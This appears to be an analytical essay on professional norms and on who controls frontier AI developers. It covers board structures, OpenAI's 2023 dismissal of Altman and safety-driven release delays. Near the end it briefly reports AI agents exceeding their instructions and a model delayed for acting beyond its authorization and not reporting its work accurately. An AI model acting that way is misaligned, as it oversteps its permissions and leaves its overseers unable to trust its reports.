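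There have been exceptions. In 2022 the committee ruled on three related complaints that bankers had prepared a pay proposal for their chief executive without the moral weighing that the oath requires. Some bank representatives think the committee should stay out of policy questions, because regulators already supervise banks and might reach the opposite conclusion. That concern is reasonable, but leaving policy to regulators means that the oath's sanction mostly reaches junior staff who break their employer's rules, and seldom the executives who write those rules.

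### Licensed staff under new owners

Doctors and nurses answer to licensing boards that are independent of their employers. Private equity buyouts of American nursing homes and hospitals have tested how much this protects patients. A private equity firm typically buys a company with a good deal of borrowed money, tries to raise its profits and sells it within several years. After a buyout, the doctors and nurses keep their licences and professional codes, but their employer has different incentives.

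In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied nursing homes using records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Homes under private equity took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. They instead relied on people's tendency to choose a nearby home, which sends otherwise similar patients to different owners. Among patients whose choice depended on distance, private equity ownership raised the death rate by 11%, though the effect may differ for other patients. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both declined.

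The results for hospitals are more mixed. *Changes in Hospital Income, Use, and Quality Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Bruch, Gondi and Song, 2020) found that income rose after a purchase, and so did some quality scores for heart attacks and pneumonia. Those scores measured whether staff carried out particular steps in treatment. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 purchased hospitals with 259 similar ones and found that complications such as falls and bloodstream infections rose by about 25% relative to the comparison group. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, though the purchased hospitals were also treating somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere.

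Kannan, Bruch and colleagues then studied emergency departments and intensive care in *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (2025). Hospitals bought by private equity firms cut spending on emergency-department salaries by about 18% compared with similar hospitals. Deaths in their emergency departments rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or about 13%. Investors do not choose hospitals at random, so some of these differences may have other causes, but the fall in staffing is a plausible explanation for the rise in deaths.

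None of this shows that doctors or nurses broke their codes. A nurse with too many patients can follow every rule she has time for, and a patient may still fall on the way to the bathroom. Her licence lets her refuse to do something dangerous, but she can't hire another nurse. The owners and managers who decide how many nurses work a shift usually need no clinical licence. Professional norms among staff therefore don't govern staffing, the most important decision. This is a reason to extend such norms to managers, provided that managers would keep them.

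### The management hat

In January 1986, Robert Lund had both the professional training and the authority to decide. He was vice president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. (He is unrelated to the fictional Peter Lund of Tarn.) The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) reconstructs the night before the launch.

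Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed the joints between them with rubber rings, which kept hot gas from escaping but stiffened in the cold. A year before Challenger's launch, engineers had found a lot of soot behind one of the seals after a launch with the joints at about 53°F. The forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder, with overnight temperatures below freezing. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah told NASA their fears by teleconference. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who knew the seals best, opposed the launch, and Robert Lund presented the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

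NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, thought the data inconclusive, since a seal had also leaked on a warm day, and he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him. But he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating that advice.

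Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Robert Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Four managers then decided without asking the engineers to vote. Lund agreed with the other three, and Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

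The seals and the forecast had not changed during that half hour. Robert Lund later told the commission that he was used to proving to NASA that a rocket was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove it would fail, and he could not. An engineer who is unsure whether a seal will hold has a reason to wait, but a manager with an impatient customer may treat the same uncertainty as permission to proceed. Lund could set the engineer's norm aside without rejecting it, by accepting that he was now acting in a role where it did not apply.

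The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagrees that managers knowingly gambled with lives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that engineers and managers at both organizations had gradually come to accept damage to the seals, because each safe return made the next bit of damage look normal. The engineers' case that evening was weak by the standards they usually applied. Vaughan's account makes Robert Lund less blameworthy, but it is hardly more reassuring about norms because, if she is right, the profession's own standard had slipped over several years without the people who shared it noticing.

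### When norms held

The Dutch disciplinary cases suggest that a clear rule helps, especially when a breach leaves a trace. An employee either had a reason to look at a customer's account or did not, and a bank's computers can record who looked. Whether an adviser favoured a loan too strongly is a matter of degree, and usually only the adviser and the customer hear the conversation. Hospitals under private equity maintained or improved their performance on some of the treatment steps that others counted, while their patients suffered more falls and infections. The finance executives in Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's survey likewise preferred cutting maintenance to adjusting audited accounts. Thiokol's engineers had no agreed temperature limit for the seals, and Mulloy complained that they were inventing a launch rule the night before a launch.

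Colleagues who can see a breach also need someone outside the company to tell. Boisjoly and Thompson watched the decision change, but they could appeal only to the managers who were changing it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation. He later told the presidential commission about the dispute, an opportunity few people who refuse an order can count on. Thiokol then moved him to a lesser job and restored him only when members of Congress threatened its contracts. He went on to lead the redesign of the joint.

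There is less evidence on alternative jobs, because none of these studies measured whether people behaved better when they could easily find work elsewhere. The labour market does not reliably punish those who behave badly. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that about half of American financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and that 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. A good job offer would make it easier for an honest manager to refuse, but the refusal protects the public only if the next person refuses too. Thiokol got its signature without replacing McDonald, because Joseph Kilminster, a vice president in Utah, signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

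## Who owns and who controls the frontier AI developers?

Morton Thiokol could overrule Allan McDonald's refusal to sign because a vice president could sign in his place. Similarly, a manager at an AI developer who refuses to release a model can hold out only until someone appoints a more willing successor. Who can appoint that successor varies widely, and in December 2026 only one of the six companies below closely resembled the kind of company that Berle and Means described.

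| Company | Who holds the economic value | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Scattered shareholders, many of them funds | The shareholders, with one vote per share | The board |
| Alphabet (Google) | Mostly outside shareholders | Two founders with about half the votes | The board, which the founders can replace |
| Meta | Mostly outside shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has 13.4% | Zuckerberg, with 60.6% of the votes | In practice only Zuckerberg, who holds the job |
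| SpaceX, including its AI division | Elon Musk and outside shareholders | Holders of ten-vote shares elect the majority | In practice only Musk, who holds the job |
| OpenAI | A charity has 26%; investors and staff have the rest | The charity | The board, which the charity can replace |
| Anthropic | Public investors, business partners and staff; the founders have roughly a tenth | A trust elects four directors of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three | The board, most of which the trust can replace |

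### Hired managers and founders with votes

Microsoft is the frontier AI developer in which ownership and control are separated. Each share has one vote, and even the largest shareholders, fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, own less than a tenth of the stock each. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, is a hired manager who owns a tiny fraction of it. Shareholders are unlikely to organize against one cautious decision, but they might well support a campaign to replace him after several bad years.

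Sundar Pichai of Alphabet is also a hired manager, but his position is closer to the one Peter Lund would have been in if Ines Marlow had kept Tarn's ten-vote shares. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of a class of stock with ten votes a share, which gave them just over half the votes in 2025. Means would have called this control through a legal device. The founders have protected their control against dilution. In 2012 Google announced that it would distribute non-voting shares, which it could later issue more of without reducing the founders' share of the vote. Shareholders sued, and Google distributed the shares in 2014 after settling.

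Meta cited the money it needs for AI when it announced a similar plan, to create a class of non-voting shares, in October 2026. At the start of that month, Zuckerberg held 13.4% of the stock and 60.6% of the votes, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. A special committee of the board proposed that his shares lose their extra votes if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. Zuckerberg indicated he would not support this. Shareholders challenged the plan in Delaware, and Meta agreed not to issue the new shares while the case is pending. The trial begins on 19 April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

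SpaceX goes a little further. Stuart Riddick, who directs sustainable investment at the fund manager Aberdeen, points out in *Anthropic Börsengang zeigt, warum Governance gerade bei KI-Unternehmen besonders wichtig ist* that SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and that these rights have no expiry date. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's public offering concentrated power in Musk.

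In all three companies, ownership and control have separated, because most of the economic value belongs to people who cannot choose the board. But this has given managers more freedom only where the manager is also the controlling founder.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies under Delaware law. According to *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, a PBC differs from an ordinary company in three ways: its charter names a public benefit, its directors must weigh that benefit and the people the company affects against shareholders' returns, and it must report on how it has done at least every two years. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

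This would have helped Lund. If a PBC's board openly accepts a permanent loss to stockholders to protect strangers, it can defend the decision by saying that it balanced the interests, as the law requires.

The law does not specify how much weight each interest gets. Under Delaware's PBC statute, directors satisfy their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. Suppose that Lund's AI developer is a PBC, and that its board must choose between releasing the model at once and spending three months on the filter. Releasing at once would earn the company $125 million more, but it would expose outsiders to $900 million more in expected damage. The board would probably pass the test if it waited, and also if it read the estimates,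 doubted them and released the model to stay ahead of a rival.

Very few people can bring a case. Under the statute, the company's public benefit does not give directors a duty to the public. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue the company over the damage, but it could not sue the directors for balancing interests badly. Only stockholders can do that, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Any large fund could meet this condition at Anthropic, but it would be more likely to sue over low profits than over a lack of caution.

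PBC law lets managers serve the public, as Dodd wanted, but it does much less to meet Berle's demand for enforceable responsibilities. The duty to balance doesn't rank the interests to be balanced, and most of the people it is supposed to protect cannot invoke it. If the board proposes it, stockholders can also remove the public benefit from the charter by a simple majority vote, unless the charter requires more. Variant's essay concludes that a PBC charter does almost nothing to hold a company to its mission once the mission becomes costly. That is right about a board that doesn't already want to be careful, but it is a little harsh as a general claim, because legal permission matters to a board that does.

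Both developers have therefore added what the legal scholars Fried and Reiter call mission guardians, who are directors or trustees whom investors do not choose and who may put the company's mission above its returns.

### The charity above OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It later raised money through a business that the charity controlled and that could pay investors only up to a limit. *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* (2026) calls this a capped profit structure. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and no cap. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the equity. Microsoft held about 27% at the time, and staff and other investors held the rest.

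The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who supervises charities' assets in the state. Under it, the Foundation keeps the authority to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). If the commercial board refused to restrain Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the Foundation could replace the board, and the new directors could dismiss him. The investors who hold nearly three-quarters of the company's value could not outvote the Foundation.

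Under the memorandum, the charity's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. California and Delaware also obtained a condition that, on questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns. This duty is far more definite than the one in the PBC statute because it settles whose interest comes first, and the attorney general can enforce it.

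Under OpenAI's own rules, the Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An approved model goes out unless the committee steps in. To block a dangerous one, the committee has to learn of the danger in time and be willing to overrule the chief executive.

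Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board they supervise, so they are largely supervising themselves. Two boards with mostly the same members come fairly close to the self-electing management that Means compared to the Catholic Church. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the charity would mainly have handed out grants. But she says of the directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

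Two of the Foundation's directors have no vote on the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

The agreement could also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the structure who would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for new terms because the current ones made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

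### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to its prospectus, the company divides profits and votes among five classes of common stock. Two of the classes consist of a single share each, and neither share carries a claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
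| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | On a few specified matters |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

Founder LLC belongs to seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes that any four of the seven can therefore direct its use.

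Anthropic's seven founders, voting together, can defeat a resolution that every outside holder of Class A shares supports. Their Class F shares carry 50.1% of the total vote. Each founder also owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which is worth 1.6% of the total vote according to Financial Express, so the seven have another 11% or so between them. That leaves the outsiders with less than 39%. The founders would keep their majority even if Anthropic sold more stock, because new shares do not dilute the Class F vote.

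Outsiders have their best chance when most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote. The Class F votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and outsiders hold more than three-quarters of the Class A votes.

Anthropic's founders hold a much smaller share of the company's value than of its votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares and reports that a block of 847 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund is about 5% of the company. These figures imply that the seven founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them together with about 2% of the value and a majority of the votes. In Means's day, Cities Service was similarly controlled through special stock, which had a par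 value of $1 million.

The founders' control is also recent. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first confidential draft of the prospectus had no founder shares and left control with the Trust. A later draft added founder shares, called Class F, with no time limit. Because the founders hold a majority of the votes, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a controlled company. Anthropic expects to use that status to include non-independent members on the committee that nominates directors.

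### What the Trust can do

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that its trustees have no financial interest in the company, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though the company's founders helped choose the first trustees. The Trust's Class T share lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the Class F vote effectively decides the other three.

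Suppose the trustees want Dario Amodei to delay a model and he refuses. They cannot order him to, because the prospectus denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They cannot dismiss him either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But they can ask the four directors they appointed to act, and if those directors will not, replace them with others who will. Four of the board's seven votes are enough to dismiss a chief executive or stop a release.

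The directors would first have to know that a decision was needed. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to leave such a release to the board. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

The Trust has had its board majority for only a short time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out the original plan, under which the Trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates its majority to April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, interrupting its majority.

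The seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors from the Trust and three others, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. For at least four months, the Trust was entitled to a majority but lacked one because it had not filled the seat.

### Who can end the Trust?

Accounts conflict on how much power Anthropic's stockholders have over its Long-Term Benefit Trust, partly because the answer seems to have changed. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026 Fortune, reporting Fried and Reiter's work, wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

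Yet the charter in force that October contained no such power. In it, loops found only a procedure for converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares, and this required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Both accounts can be true, because the company charter and the agreement that set up the Trust are separate documents. loops presumed that the investors' power was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

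The listing brought in new voters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzed the October prospectus in the newsletter thezvi, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That would explain the Class E shares, which give employees votes on a few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The Class T share has no expiry date, but according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing provides for its possible end.

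Anthropic amended the prospectus several times before it listed, and the exact majorities needed to end the Trust remain uncertain. Probably, outside investors can no longer end it without the founders, and the founders need the employees' support to do so. If so, the Trust is well protected from shareholders who want faster profits, but less well protected from the company's staff and the managers it exists to check. The Trust could probably act against a chief executive whose colleagues disagreed with him, but founders with the staff's support might be able to remove its powers first.

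The Class F and Class E shares disappear once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the Trust would still elect four. KSL reports that directors would also start serving staggered terms. On a typical staggered board, only about a third of the seats are up for election each year, so a hostile buyer needs two annual meetings to win a majority.

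The Trust would then be the strongest body in the company. Mowshowitz expects this to happen only well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to be far more capable than people. If that is right, the founders will make the decisions that the Trust exists to make.

### What this means for a norm of restraint

The theory of the professional manager describes people like Nadella. He has a reputation among his peers and might want another job, so their opinion can influence him, and his shareholders are too scattered to overrule him on a single release. He still has to satisfy a board that expects profits. As with takeovers, his best protection would be a norm that every plausible successor shared. Pichai also has a reputation to lose, but Page and Brin would have to accept the norm as well. They do not run the company day to day, and they do not need the good opinion of other chief executives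 to keep their votes.

Zuckerberg and Musk have more discretion than any hired manager. No shareholder vote could remove either of them for releasing a dangerous model, or for holding one back for years at great cost to shareholders. Restraint in these companies depends on one man's conscience, unless a penalty comes from outside the company. A profession that could bar its members from running an AI developer would have such a penalty. A majority of the votes would not protect a member from losing his licence, and that threat would constrain him much more than disapproval from peers.

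Riddick considers founder control as an investor and concludes that shareholders who cannot easily replace the directors should at least be able to find out how the company chose them. Where a company shields its mission from shareholders, they should also know who interprets the mission and what happens if that interpretation turns out to be wrong. The public has the same interest in this information, even though its members usually own no shares.

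Anthropic is unusual because its seven founders share the vote. Most of them know the work well enough to recognize a reckless release, and four of them can outvote the chief executive on anything that goes to shareholders. This makes them more like a body of professional peers than anything at Meta or SpaceX. But they all work for the same company and have similar fortunes in its stock, and their agreements do not bind managers at Google.

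Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation have the power to replace the people in charge for the sake of someone other than shareholders, which Berle said was missing. However, each enforces one company's mission. That mission is closer to a company policy than to a professional norm by the test of who can release a manager from a rule, particularly if Anthropic's founders and staff can vote the Trust away.

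The guardians also need a standard to judge managers by. At the time of the filing, Anthropic's four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. People with that experience could tell if a chief executive had lied to them, but to judge whether he had released a model after too little testing, they would need to know how much testing a competent manager in his position would have demanded. A hospital's trustees face the same difficulty with surgeons, but they can rely on standards that the surgeons' profession has written.

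## Have the boards of AI developers upheld such norms?

Directors who could not judge a safety test may still notice when their chief executive misleads them. They can therefore enforce a norm of candour towards the board without a technical standard, and managers who disagree about the dangers of AI could all accept that norm. OpenAI's directors tried to enforce it in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He had his job back five days later, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

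### Five days in November 2023

The directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI's business had no duty to make money for its investors. Each investor had received a notice advising them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reconstruct what happened next from press reports.

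At noon on Friday 17 November, the other directors, except Brockman, told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and removing him from the board. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, had heard only minutes before. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay on as a manager, but he resigned the same day.

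Over the weekend, Microsoft publicly supported the new leadership and privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return, while OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

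On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. The board told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join it to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying that they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted doing so. The board gave in on Wednesday 22 November. Altman became chief executive again, every director except D'Angelo agreed to step down, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his own seat on the board the following March.

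The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote had overruled them. They lost because Microsoft was ready to employ him and anyone who followed him. Suppose that Tarn's board dismisses Peter Lund for hiding the results of the sensor test. A competitor hires him that weekend and offers jobs to all of Tarn's engineers. If they accept, the board still has the factory but nobody to run it, and the competitor may sell the heater anyway under its own name.

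In a working profession, other employers would hesitate to hire someone whose peers had disciplined him. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, offered Altman a job about two days after OpenAI's board accused Altman of a lack of candour. Microsoft had a great deal of money at stake, but Nadella also had little basis for judging the accusation, because the board had published no evidence. A disciplinary committee would have had to hear Altman's side and give reasons, and other chief executives could then have decided whether to respect its ruling.

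### Testimony, and a verdict about timing

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, later sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of abandoning the charity's mission and profiting from doing so. Several people involved in Altman's dismissal gave evidence at the trial, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026, although the case was not about the dismissal.

"We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. They also increasingly doubted that the charity's board was really overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise sharply. She said that after Altman's dismissal, the directors heard that he and Brockman were phoning employees and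 telling them there had been "an evil coup".

Murati similarly complained in recorded testimony of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said he had at times deceived her and others. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

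None of these witnesses is neutral. McCauley lost her board seat over the affair, and Murati and Sutskever left to found companies that could compete with OpenAI. Still, McCauley and Murati described much the same behaviour, which makes it less likely that the board invented its stated reason. The evidence also gives reason to doubt that colleagues will enforce a norm of candour. Murati thought that Altman had deceived people, and Sutskever had worried about him for a year, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. They may have preferred keeping a chief executive they distrusted to losing the company.

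Stokel-Walker reports that a later independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. These reasons are hard to separate, because outside directors learn about a model's dangers mainly from managers and cannot check whether the chief executive is being careful if they cannot rely on what he tells them. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards.

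On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline set by the statute of limitations for both of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it to do so.

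The jury was also only advisory, which left the decision to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed with the jurors and dismissed the case, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for their finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk had asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Law reports that the case is going to appeal with its central claims still untested. The dismissal therefore does not show that the court approved of how OpenAI's directors or managers had behaved.

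### Directors and their other interests

Of the six people on OpenAI's board when the crisis began, only Altman and D'Angelo remained by December 2025. Fried and Reiter presume that OpenAI chose the new directors partly because it expected them to behave differently from the old ones.

Before the crisis, OpenAI's main protection against conflicts of interest was a rule that only a minority of its directors could have a financial stake in the business, and independent directors could have none. According to Fried and Reiter, even Altman once counted as independent, although he ran the company, because he owned no shares in it. The 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware is stricter. It requires most directors of the commercial company to be neither employees nor managers, and to have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the commercial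 company's own board decides whether a director meets the second condition.

Outside work can also make a director more independent. Before the dismissal, Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. A chief executive might reasonably object when a director publicly praises a competitor, but a board that expects its members to keep such views private is asking them to put loyalty to the company above the standards of their profession. Robert Lund of Morton Thiokol faced much the same request when his superior told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

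The directors of the OpenAI Foundation have a subtler interest in profit, even if they own no shares, because they decide which causes receive the proceeds of the foundation's stake in the business. Fried and Reiter point out that a director who gives up profit for safety also gives up some of this influence. The effect is probably small for any single release.

At Anthropic, one of the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust was also a manager. Fried and Reiter list the Trust's four appointees in April 2026 as Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, Vas Narasimhan and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, whose stake was worth about $7 billion that February. The three other directors were Dario Amodei, Chris Liddell and Yasmin Razavi, who works for Spark Capital, an investor in the company. If the Trust's three outside appointees had wanted to stop a release and the other four directors had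 wanted to go ahead, the outsiders would have lost, even though the Trust had chosen a majority of the board. The trustees could have replaced Daniela Amodei, or she might have voted with the outsiders against her brother. But the Trust's majority was a weaker check on management than it would have been if all four appointees had been outsiders.

The Trust's membership has changed quickly. Of its five original trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah remained in January 2026, when two of the five seats were empty. Another original trustee, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He has helped to oversee both Anthropic and OpenAI, and is one of the few people who have been able to compare them from the inside. That could be useful, because a standard becomes professional only when the same people expect it of competing firms.

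### Who has delayed a model?

Altman or his delegate approves releases under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For a long time, nobody outside the company could tell whether the charity's Safety and Security Committee had ever stopped one. In a November 2025 interview, published in The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the committee's chairman would not say whether it had, because its proceedings were confidential.

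Kolter was more forthcoming at Musk's trial. He testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage. His testimony is the best public evidence that a board committee at an AI developer has restrained its managers. In their coverage, Kolter did not name the models, say how long the delays lasted or explain what the committee was worried about. The requests might have changed little, if Altman was already planning to wait, or they might have prevented something serious.

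The committee had only four members when Kolter gave the interview, and it depends heavily on the company's employees for information. Kolter told the court that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. If those people disagree with Altman, the committee needs a way to hear about it that does not go through him.

OpenAI's managers have also held models back themselves. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required. On 28 September OpenAI said it would delay another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026) writes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that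 the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization or for reporting its work to the user.

Neither of the two reports on GPT-6.1 Astra mentions the committee. As far as the public can tell, researchers objected and managers listened, which is how a professional norm ought to work most of the time. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure because it had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The delay shows that managers can hold back a product when their own staff object and the company is under public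 scrutiny. A board matters more when nobody outside the company knows of a reason to object.

The evidence about Anthropic's Trust is thinner. Fried and Reiter describe the Trust's appointments in detail, but no occasion on which the trustees stopped or changed a decision. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise to pause work on dangerous models, so that it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable one. They attribute the change to competition and do not say what the trustees thought of it. The Trust is not publicly known to have stopped anything, though it may have intervened privately, as OpenAI's committee did when it asked for delays that outsiders learned of only later.

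### Too weak to resist

Most critics expect mission guardians to do too little. The legal scholars Levine Schnur and Ofir, whom Fried and Reiter quote, argue that directors appointed to serve the public at firms such as OpenAI usually lack "shareholder backing or financial leverage", which makes their influence "largely symbolic". Investors can refuse to put more money in and founders can threaten to leave, but guardians have nothing the company needs beyond their votes.

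Roberto Tallarita, another legal scholar, made a similar argument soon after Altman's return. He wrote that AI developers need so much cash that even creative forms of governance "will struggle to tame the profit motive". He later added that the attorneys general who are supposed to enforce a charity's duties are usually too busy and short-staffed to do it well.

OpenAI's crisis fits this view closely. The board had complete legal control of the business but still lost to a wealthy partner and to its own staff, who could work elsewhere. Kolter's testimony is evidence against this view, since a committee without financial leverage asked for two delays. But a delay of a few weeks harms a company much less than losing its chief executive. Guardians may be able to win small disputes because nobody thinks those disputes are worth fighting over.

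### Ben & Jerry's

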